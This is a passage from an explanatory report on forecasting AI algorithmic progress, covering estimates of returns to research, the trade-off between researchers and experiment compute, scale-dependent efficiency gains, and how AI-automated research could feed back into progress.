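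The equation also has no limit on efficiency. A keeps growing as long as research input grows, although any given capability must require some minimum amount of computing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the same equation and accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how far away these limits are. A forecaster can add a ceiling, as Cotra did with her fixed trends, where she allowed at most five orders of magnitude of improvement. In the example above, ten years on the fixed trend would use up nearly all of that, while ten years of constant research input would use up about one order of magnitude.

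A related problem is that the equation puts no limit on speed. With enough researchers, any amount of progress could happen in a day. Chan and colleagues observe that, in reality, researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also note that economists have tested these models against growth of a few percent a year. AI software has been improving far faster, so even the ordinary use of the equation for AI is an extrapolation.

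Finally, AI researchers borrow ideas from other fields, and a count of AI researchers misses the people who produced those ideas. Erdil and colleagues quote a group of economists, including Jones, who wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because the price depended on research into electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not tell whose work to count. According to Chan and colleagues, the omission matters little if the neighbouring fields grow at the same rate as AI research. But if AI research stopped growing while the other fields kept growing, efficiency would probably rise more than 6.5-fold in five years.

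Borrowing matters even more for a single company. Jones warns against applying the equation to one country, since Luxembourg and Singapore also grow through ideas from researchers elsewhere. An AI developer that froze its research budget could still adopt methods its competitors published, so its efficiency would depend mostly on research input across the field.

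## Does the evidence show that research effort sets the pace?

A forecaster needs a value for r, the returns to research, to use the input-driven equation. Forecasters usually estimate r by assuming that the field is on the steady growth path and dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. The result measures how much progress extra research brings if research drives progress, but that assumption is much harder to test than r is to calculate.

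### Dividing one growth rate by another

Cunningham and colleagues make this estimate for AI. They assume that efficiency triples each year, the rate Ho and colleagues measured in 2024. For research input, they average the growth of its parts, weighting each by its share of research spending. If a company spends its budget well, the last dollar brings the same progress whichever input it buys, so an input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes. Staff at the leading AI developers has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research input has also tripled each year. This gives an r of 1.

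Ho and Whitfill, in a 2025 post for Epoch AI, make a similar calculation for OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, the company's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. If computing has a weight of two-thirds and staff one-third, research input grew at about 1.15, or 3.2-fold a year. If efficiency tripled each year, r is 0.96. The two results are close mainly because both calculations use the same rate of algorithmic progress. When Ho and Whitfill count published papers on language processing instead, their central estimate of r is above 1.

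### Estimates from other fields

The best-known estimates come from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. For the whole US economy, they measured results by total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. They estimated research effort by dividing investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education. From 1948 to 2014, effort grew by 5.15% a year and productivity by 1.41%, so simple division gives an r of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a more elaborate method and got about 0.32. Either way, research effort had to double between three and four times for productivity to double once.

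Erdil and colleagues reanalysed these data and made similar estimates for software. For the chess program Stockfish, they had 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. In each of four other fields, they had only an average rate of efficiency growth, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers in the field. Two of these fields, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), belong to AI. The other two are SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming, a method for solving planning problems.

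| Field | Research input doubles every | Efficiency doubles every | r by simple division | r by a fuller method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.1 years | 0.75 years | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Stockfish | 3 years | 1.3 years | 2.4 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 8 years | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
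| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 9.5 years | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |
| US economy, 1948–2014 | 13 years | 49 years | 0.27 | 0.25 (standard error 0.06) |

(The ranges are 90% intervals. For the four fields with paper counts, the doubling time of research input follows from the other figures.)

These numbers are less certain than they look. For the four fields with a single growth rate, Erdil and colleagues started with a range for r of about 0.03 to 37 and used that one rate to narrow it. They warn that the results are sensitive to how they set the starting range. They got the two-year figure for SAT solvers by combining Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

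For Stockfish, simple division gives almost three times the fuller estimate. Division is valid only when efficiency is growing at its steady rate, and Stockfish's growth was probably far from that rate. Erdil and colleagues estimate a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, and at those values a gap between actual growth and the steady rate takes nearly eight years to halve. AI's research input has been growing much faster than Stockfish's, so its efficiency growth should approach the steady rate sooner. Even if AI's λ were as low as Stockfish's, the gap would halve in about 19 months.

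Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, rely heavily on Epoch AI's estimates to argue that returns to research may be high enough for progress to speed up significantly once AI systems do the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, extend this work. They start from the figure for computer vision and adjust it for a future in which AI systems do all the research and the supply of computing is fixed.

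| Adjustment | r after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting value, from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI system more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve systems after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

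The initial 1.4 counts doublings of training efficiency, while the final 1.2 counts doublings of the useful work that AI systems can do when the only input that grows is the labour of human or AI researchers. The 1.2 is therefore not a correction of the 1.4. Davidson and Houlden give the 1.2 a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Most of the adjustments are judgments, and the intermediate values vary by nearly a factor of three.

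The largest cut, from 3 to 1.7, comes from using a slower measured rate of progress. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency in computer vision doubles every 9 months, while Hernandez and Brown found a doubling time of 16 months by tracking a single level of accuracy. Davidson and Houlden prefer the slower rate for a world with fixed hardware, so they multiply r by 9/16.

### How fast is efficiency growing?

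For language models, the choice of efficiency growth rate matters even more. If research input triples each year, r is 0.37 when efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, 1 when it grows threefold and 2.1 when it grows tenfold. All three efficiency growth rates appear in the recent literature.

The lowest estimate comes from experiments. Ho and colleagues' 2024 figures imply that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by removing important innovations from small models and measuring how much each had contributed. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated from other papers that the rest added less than another tenfold. Together that is less than a hundredfold over eleven years, or at most about 1.5× a year, compared with 2.5× for the full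 22,000. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach gets a similar figure of 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed.

These low figures leave out part of what developers have gained. Some improvements appear only in large training runs, and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate rises to about 2.5× a year at the scale of the largest runs. Holding the data fixed also excludes gains from better data, which may be the biggest source of progress. A rate of 1.5× is therefore a poor guide to how fast the compute requirement for a large model has been falling, though it may be a better guide to what research achieves when training runs stop growing.

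The threefold rate is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anson Ho's primer for Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× a year, recalculated with newer data. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. According to the primer, Parker Whitfill argues that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate up to nine times slower, or substantially faster.

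Other evidence, however, supports a rate near 3× a year. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 gives 2× to 5× a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is about 2.5× a year, close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues find for large runs.

Ho's tenfold rate is a personal best guess that also covers post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Several recent measurements are as high or higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability scale, gives 6× a year by its main method and 10× or 20× by two others. MIRI finds 16× to 60× for models released from 2023 to 2025.

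| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | r if research input triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Small training runs, 2012–2023 | 0.37 |
| 2.5× | Large training runs, 2012–2023 | 0.83 |
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.0 |
| 6× | Recent models, mostly pre-training | 1.6 |
| 10× | Ho's guess for all training | 2.1 |
| 16× to 60× | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 2.5 to 3.7 |

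The high estimates share several weaknesses. Developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, and even less about post-training. Many of the estimates come from drawing a line through a handful of models that reached the same score with less and less compute, and this method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that rate over a year gives a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. Developers may also tune models to do well on the tests that researchers use to measure progress.

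Another reason Ho doubts the tenfold rate is that it would imply a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. Some of the difference could come from better data, including synthetic data, which developers often generate with larger models. But the usual measurements leave out the computing used to train those larger models, so they overstate the saving.

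For pre-training up to 2023, the best-supported estimate of efficiency growth is about 3× a year, because several methods with different weaknesses give results between 2× and 5×. Efficiency has probably grown faster since then if post-training counts, and 10× a year is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it well. A reasonable single estimate for r is about 1, though values from about 0.4 to somewhat above 2 are plausible.

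A faster rate of progress doesn't necessarily mean a higher r, because research input may have grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on training data, which isn't included in a count of researchers and chips. If research input, properly measured, had grown tenfold a year, tenfold annual progress would again give an r of 1. The two rates also need to cover the same years. Cunningham and colleagues compare efficiency growth from 2012 to 2023 with hiring mostly from 2022 to 2025. If research input grew more slowly in the earlier period, their r of 1 is too low.

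### Research effort and the calendar rise together

All these estimates of r assume that the measured research effort caused the measured progress. Dividing the growth of AI efficiency by the growth of any other rising quantity, such as the number of solar panels, would also give a number. To show that research matters, one has to show that progress was faster when research effort was greater, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

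At the growth rates above, US research effort rose about 30-fold between 1948 and 2014, but the growth rate of productivity did not increase nearly as much. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas became much harder to find, so ever more researchers were needed to keep productivity growing. But the data would look the same if the number of researchers, as they measure it, had no effect on productivity growth.

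Erdil and colleagues tested the second explanation by fitting the equation twice, once with λ free to vary and once with λ set to zero, which removes research input. Letting λ vary improved the fit too little to rule out chance (p = 0.13). They also refitted the model to 100 simulated versions of the data, and in six of them λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. They conclude that the data alone give only weak evidence that this measure of research affects productivity at all. Both series rise so smoothly that their correlation is 0.974, so for separating the two exponents, 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations.

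The data on AI are worse in one respect, because Ho and colleagues assumed a constant rate of progress. Their result is one average for the whole period, so it can't show whether progress sped up in years when research grew faster. Dividing this average by the growth of research gives a value for r, but it doesn't test whether the input-driven model fits better than the fixed trend.

### Finding variation in research effort

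Comparing fields is one way to separate the effect of research from the passage of time. The table above lists fields in order of how fast their research input grew, and efficiency growth follows the same order, from computer vision down to the US economy. We would expect this pattern if research effort sets the pace.

Computer chips don't fit the pattern. By Jones's figures, research effort on chips doubled roughly every ten years, about as slowly as in linear programming. But the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, while efficiency in linear programming took more than six years to double. A doubling of effort evidently achieves much more in some fields than in others. Fast progress may also cause research effort to grow, since people join fields that are already moving fast. For example, many researchers took up deep learning for images because AlexNet had done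 so well in 2012. The comparison gives some support to the input-driven model, but not enough to choose a value of r for AI.

Changes within a single field are a better comparison, because the subject and the measurements stay the same. Stockfish is the best case so far, since its number of tests per day rose and fell much more irregularly than the number of American researchers. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that research input has no effect (p = 0.004). They also fitted both models to the first 80% of the data and used them to predict the rest. The model with research input gave the later results about 16 times the probability that the fixed-trend model did.

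That is a modest advantage, and Erdil and colleagues treat it cautiously. Volunteers may run more tests when the program is improving quickly, which would make testing look more effective than it is. Economists would normally look for an outside event that changed the number of tests without otherwise affecting progress, but Erdil and colleagues found none. The tests are also closer to experiment compute than to the number of people looking for ideas. AI research in general also lacks the single clear measure of success that a chess program has.

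AI research may be going through a similar change now. Spending and hiring have risen very fast since 2022, and measured rates of progress for 2023 to 2025 are well above the threefold rate for earlier years. An input-driven model could explain the higher rates, but so could a change in what researchers measure, since the newer figures include post-training and concentrate on catching up with existing models. Ho thinks progress may have accelerated but is unsure how fast it was before. A sharp slowdown in hiring and computing budgets would be a clearer test. If efficiency kept growing at the old rate for several years afterwards, the fixed trend would have much stronger support than it does today.

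Experiments could settle more, because they let researchers assign effort at random. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving different researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each improves the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to vary staff and computing across teams. Since this is expensive, they suggest using AI agents instead of human staff, or asking managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

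Cunningham and colleagues also describe a small study by the research group METR that comes close to such an experiment. An AI agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, and METR compared its progress with the amount spent. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its gains almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer, at an estimated cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. More effort did bring more progress, but returns fell much faster for the agent than for humans. However, the agent's results come from a single run, and METR estimated the cost of human work from interviews.

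Even a good experiment lasting several months could show how much faster a larger team works, which mostly depends on λ, but would show much less about β, because efficiency would have to rise a long way before improvements became noticeably harder to find. Ho and Whitfill add that some improvements work in small training runs and fail in large ones. Checking for this takes a training run as big as the largest commercial ones, which few organisations can afford.

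### Can such weak estimates support a forecast?

Ho and Whitfill argue that work so far on the returns to research has used flawed data and models. Counts of papers or staff miss ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. University research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise r. But if part of the measured efficiency gain comes from larger training runs, research accounts for less of it and r should be lower, and nobody knows the size of either correction.

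Erdil and colleagues argue that a measure of research input should at least explain progress better than a model with no research input before anyone uses it for prediction. They often find that no available measure does. A sceptic can reasonably say that a model with a poorly measured r only looks more scientific than a trend line, and that its extra parameters give the forecaster more chances to be wrong.

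The failure of these tests is weak evidence for a fixed trend, though. With so few effective observations, the US data could hardly have shown an effect even if research caused all the growth. The best-fitting λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, so the data are about as consistent with a λ of 2.6 as with zero. There is also a strong reason to expect some effect, because people have to invent and test better algorithms, and efficiency would stop improving if everyone stopped. It remains uncertain how much the pace changes when research grows by more or less than usual.

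A forecaster can also predict the effect of a slowdown without knowing r very well because, whatever r is, efficiency growth eventually falls by the same proportion as research growth. In the earlier example, where research growth slowed from a tripling each year to a continuous rate of 25%, the halving time lengthens by a factor of 4.4. It goes from 21 months to 90 if efficiency had been growing 1.5-fold a year, from 7.6 to 33 if threefold, and from 3.6 to 16 if tenfold. The starting rate is uncertain, but a forecaster who uses a fixed trend has to choose one too. Unlike a fixed trend, this forecast also requires estimates of how fast research input has been growing and how fast it will grow.

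The sceptics' objection is much stronger when AI systems supply a growing share of the research. The growth of research input then depends on the efficiency it helps to produce, so errors in r compound. If r is above 1, progress can accelerate without more people or chips, and the best current estimates fall on both sides of 1.

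## Is progress limited by researchers or by computing for experiments?

A single measure of research input works well enough while the number of researchers and the amount of computing grow together. Both have been growing fast at the leading AI companies, so it has mattered little which of them drives algorithmic progress. But computing depends on chip factories, electricity and investors' money, and its growth could slow while companies keep hiring. The pace of algorithmic progress would then depend on whether extra researchers can make up for the experiments that companies lack the computing to run.

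### Ten times the researchers, the same computing

Researchers think of possible improvements, and experiments test them, usually in training runs smaller than the final one. Let L be the number of researchers and E the experiment compute. Economists often combine two such inputs with this formula:

R = (γ · E^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of computing, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its computing per researcher by σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, a shortage of one makes adding more of the other nearly useless. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = E^γ · L^(1−γ).

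Suppose γ is one half and E, L and R all start at 1. A company increases its number of researchers tenfold but buys no more computing. If σ is 2, research input rises to (0.5 + 0.5 · √10)², or about 4.3. If σ is 0.5, it rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8.

| σ | R with 10× the researchers | R with 100× | R with 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
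| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a σ of 0.5, research input can never exceed twice its initial level, however many people the company hires. With a σ of 0, each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, so the new hires have no computing to work with. If λ is 1 and the halving time was 7.6 months, increasing the number of researchers tenfold initially shortens it to 1.8 months when σ is 2, but only to 4.2 months when σ is 0.5.

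For small changes, σ hardly matters. Hiring 10% more researchers raises R by about 5% whether σ is 2 or 0.5. A forecaster can therefore ignore σ as long as staff and computing grow at similar rates, but σ becomes very important if only one of them grows for a long time.

### Evidence from four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ for AI research. They looked at how companies changed their computing per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The headcounts come from a commercial database and include staff who do no research. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They priced computing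 at the cost of renting the chips that each company probably had.

Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research computing. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company in every year.

The first version of the model treats research computing as an ordinary input. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies increased their computing per employee by more than the price change would explain if σ were 1. The estimated σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so researchers and computing are good substitutes in this version.

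The second version uses the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its final model, which Whitfill and Wu measure by dividing research computing by training computing. A company with equal amounts of both can run one full-size experiment, or a thousand if it can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size. Because final models kept growing, the cost of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages, yet wages made up a falling share of research costs. This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

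Whitfill and Wu see reasons to favour each version. The first uses better data. But if it were correct, adding the size of the final training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, which instead fell from 2.58 to about zero. The first version's estimate is also less stable. It falls to 1.49 when they use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. In the second version, σ stays between −0.77 and 0.13. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, although a σ of 0.89 would make the inputs mild complements.

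The second version assumes that research computing is always a third of training computing. This is a serious problem because it means the number of near-full-size experiments never changes in the data, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be "badly wrong" if the real ratio changed. Training computing also appears on both sides of the regression, so the close fit (R² of 0.98) is partly automatic.

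Taken literally, the second result also implies that research input did not grow, even though efficiency rose severalfold every few years, because the number of experiments stayed the same and extra researchers achieved nothing without more experiments. The input-driven equation allows this only if β is about 0. Efficiency would then keep growing at the same rate with the same number of experiments, as in a fixed-trend model.

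In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. In addition to concerns about the quality of the data, they say it is unclear whether companies need more computing for experiments as their final training runs grow. Chan and colleagues also say the evidence on whether computing is a bottleneck is mixed.

### How companies divide their computing

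Companies' spending suggests that they find experiments at least very valuable. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much three companies spent on the training runs that produced their released models. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from the companies' IPO filings. They then estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, chip speed and rental prices.

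| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, but also to generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time.

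These figures seem very different from Whitfill and Wu's ratio, which has training taking three-quarters of OpenAI's computing in the same year, presumably because the two sources define training differently. A wrong ratio would not bias Whitfill and Wu's estimates if it stayed the same over time, but nobody has a long enough series to check whether it did. Cotra expected the cost of a whole project to fall to between 2 and 10 times that of its final run, but in 2024 OpenAI's computing alone still cost about ten times as much as its final runs.

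MiniMax's higher share is weak evidence that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy methods that already work. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model with a very uncertain budget, and without its video models, its share falls to about 12%, similar to Z.ai's. Epoch AI also doubts that borrowed ideas could make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing. A follower still has to work out which methods matter, then spend perhaps three months on a new training run while the leaders move further ahead.

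High spending on experiments, however, reflects how much companies value a little more computing at current prices. That is closer to the weight γ and doesn't establish the value of σ. A higher weight on computing still reduces what hiring can achieve. If computing has a weight of two-thirds and σ is 1, ten times as many researchers raise research input only 2.2-fold.

### Gains that appear only in large training runs

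Computing can also affect measured algorithmic progress without any experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gains they could explain to the move from the LSTM to the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more in larger training runs, and the researchers estimate that the second cuts the computing needed almost tenfold at the scale of the largest runs.

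In one study's small training runs, with models of at most 29 million parameters, the part of the error that training can remove fell in proportion to C^(−0.093) for the transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. With these exponents, each time a transformer's training compute grows tenfold, the compute an LSTM needs to match it grows about 24-fold, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4. The error of a transformer trained without four later improvements, such as a better activation function, fell almost as steeply as the modern transformer's, so those improvements help by about the same factor at any scale.

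The rates given earlier for pre-training, 2.5× a year for the largest runs and 1.5× for small ones, are halving times of about 9 and 20 months. The sensitivity analysis in a revised version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper has a lower central estimate for the largest runs, about 2.1× a year. This estimate is uncertain because they extrapolate from runs of about 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs a million times larger. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives rates from about 1.8× to 2.6× a year.

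A trend in algorithmic efficiency fitted to calendar years may partly reflect growth in computing. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained the same transformer design every year, matching the size of that year's largest training run, the transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. Its efficiency would not rise at all relative to an earlier transformer of the same design. Training compute for the largest models has grown by about 4.2× a year, so a statistical model that allows only for steady yearly improvement could easily attribute the effect of larger runs to new algorithms.

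If training runs stopped growing, this part of the trend would stop too. Over five years, the 2.5× rate would give a 98-fold gain in efficiency, while the small-scale rate would give less than an 8-fold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar comparison using the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold (doubling about every 7 months) if the size of the runs followed the frontier, but only 155-fold (doubling about every 13 months) if it stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the transformer, so progress at a fixed scale would have been much slower without an invention of that kind.

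Gains could actually depend even more on scale. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, with a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other papers that estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold for large runs, and in both the gain increases with the amount of computing.

However, these results concern pre-training, and some recent gains came from post-training and better data. MIRI found a rate of 16× to 60× a year for catching up with existing models. This would be hard to explain if recent methods helped only in ever larger runs, although data generated by larger models may account for part of it. The evidence suggests that a substantial part of the measured progress in pre-training came from larger runs, but it does not suggest that algorithmic progress in general would stop without them.

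### A forecast driven by experiment compute alone

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues published a forecast of how slower growth in computing would affect the time horizon of AI agents, a measure from METR. Experiment compute is the only research input in their forecast. An agent's time horizon is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

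In the model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, A · C, where C is the physical computing in a training run. Software efficiency follows the standard equation with E in place of R:

dA/dt ∝ E^λ · A^(1−β)

On the steady growth path, A grows r times as fast as E. Whitfill and colleagues assume that companies keep dividing their computing between training and experiments in the same way, so that C and E grow at the same rate, g. Then:

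growth rate of the time horizon = s · (g + r · g) = s · (1 + r) · g

The time horizon rises by s% when effective compute rises by 1%, and s is estimated at about 0.45. Because both terms contain g, the growth rate of computing, halving g halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The forecast depends on s staying constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes trained with the same methods. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between effective compute and capability but doesn't test whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress.

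They projected future computing from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and then held growth at its 2029–2030 rate. They assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing as it had since 2018. On this path, OpenAI's computing grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. Agents reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, whereas extending the past trend gives 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If s falls as models grow, as the levelling off might suggest, even a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by seven years instead of two.

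OpenAI's projections are only one possible path, but there are other reasons to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in computing used for the largest training runs since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, and on current trends the largest will reach that length around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, if they can get them.

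A fixed-trend forecast would predict a much milder effect from slower growth in computing. The time horizon would grow at a rate of s · (g + a), where a is the constant growth rate of software efficiency, so only g would fall. If r is 0.95, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, and the growth rate of computing halves, the doubling time of the time horizon lengthens from 7 months to 14 in the compute-driven model, but only to 9.4 months with a fixed trend in software.

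The same contrast applies to forecasts of transformative AI. Suppose that effective compute must grow by nine orders of magnitude, as in the earlier example, and that physical compute has been growing 4× a year and software efficiency 3×.

| Growth of physical computing | Fixed trend: growth of A | Years to the target | Compute-driven: growth of A | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× a year | 3× a year | 8.3 | 3× a year | 8.3 |
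| 2× a year | 3× a year | 11.6 | 1.7× a year | 16.7 |
| None | 3× a year | 18.9 | Slows towards zero | Practically never |

A slowdown that would delay the date by a little over three years if algorithmic progress followed a fixed trend delays it by more than eight if computing also drives the research. The 16.7-year figure is for an immediate slowdown in efficiency growth. If the slowdown is gradual and λ is 1, the date comes about five months earlier.

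Leaving out researchers makes little difference to this result. Whitfill and colleagues also sketch a version that includes both staff and computing, with σ equal to 1. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year while the growth rate of computing halved, the growth rate of the time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. Part of the reason is that slower growth in computing also means smaller training runs, which would lower the first term even if research effort were fixed. They add that a company short of money for chips would probably hire more slowly.

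The larger doubt about Whitfill and colleagues' forecast is its use of raw experiment compute as the input to algorithmic progress, which neither of Whitfill and Wu's two results supports. In their first version, researchers can replace computing fairly easily, so continued hiring would offset much of a slowdown in computing growth. In their second, progress depends on the number of near-full-size experiments. If training runs and research computing both grow more slowly, companies can still run as many of these experiments as before, so algorithmic progress would not slow. The forecast is best read as an estimate of how bad a slowdown could be if ideas are plentiful and chips for testing them are scarce. Whitfill and colleagues note that their assumption about experiment compute rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems speed up research without more computing.

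### Can software improve when computing does not grow?

Researchers who cannot get more computing can make better use of what they have by thinking longer about which ideas to test, designing experiments that answer several questions, and getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, learning to predict full-size results from runs half as large would double the number of useful experiments without new chips.

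Mixed-integer programming software improved steadily for two decades when measured on fixed hardware, which shows that software can improve for a long time without faster machines to run it on. But its developers tested their ideas on ever faster computers, so these gains don't prove that research can continue without more computing.

The dependence on large training runs may partly reflect what researchers chose to work on. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further adds nothing. Companies expected their training runs to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If they expected computing to stay fixed, they would have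 more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. The slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale would then understate what researchers could achieve with a determined effort to improve small runs.

Forethought argues that dependence on scale could imply either slow or fast progress at constant computing. It most obviously suggests that such progress has been slow and will stay slow. But if each increase in computing makes new methods worth using, researchers may not have had time to explore the methods suited to today's largest runs. If computing stopped growing after training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, there might therefore be many more improvements left to find than if it stopped at 10²⁷. Larger experiments also make such improvements easier to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would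 beat an LSTM by a wide margin, whereas in a small run careful tuning of the LSTM could hide the difference.

These arguments make a complete standstill unlikely, but none of them shows that efficiency would keep growing at its old rate. They also suggest that progress after a freeze would depend heavily on how much thought researchers could put into each experiment. Companies could not hire enough people to increase this effort a hundredfold, but AI systems that do research might supply the labour. The value of σ would then matter far more than it has so far.

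## What happens when AI systems do part of the research?

When AI systems do part of the research, the input-driven equation becomes a feedback loop. Research effort improves software efficiency, and better software makes AI systems more capable and cheaper to run, so they can contribute more research effort. This can bring a forecast date forward, because AI systems help with the last part of the work. It can also make progress keep speeding up after that date without more people or chips, but a forecaster can expect the first effect without the second.

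The simplest way to add AI labour to R is to count AI systems as extra researchers. Tadepalli objects that enough weak researchers could then replace any strong one. This would imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't.

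### From automated tasks to research effort

Let x be the share of research tasks that AI systems do, with each task weighted by the human working time it needs. Researchers drop these tasks and spread their time over the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1−x) times as much human work as before. If AI output on the automated tasks rises by the same factor, so does research effort as a whole:

new effort / old effort = 1/(1−x)

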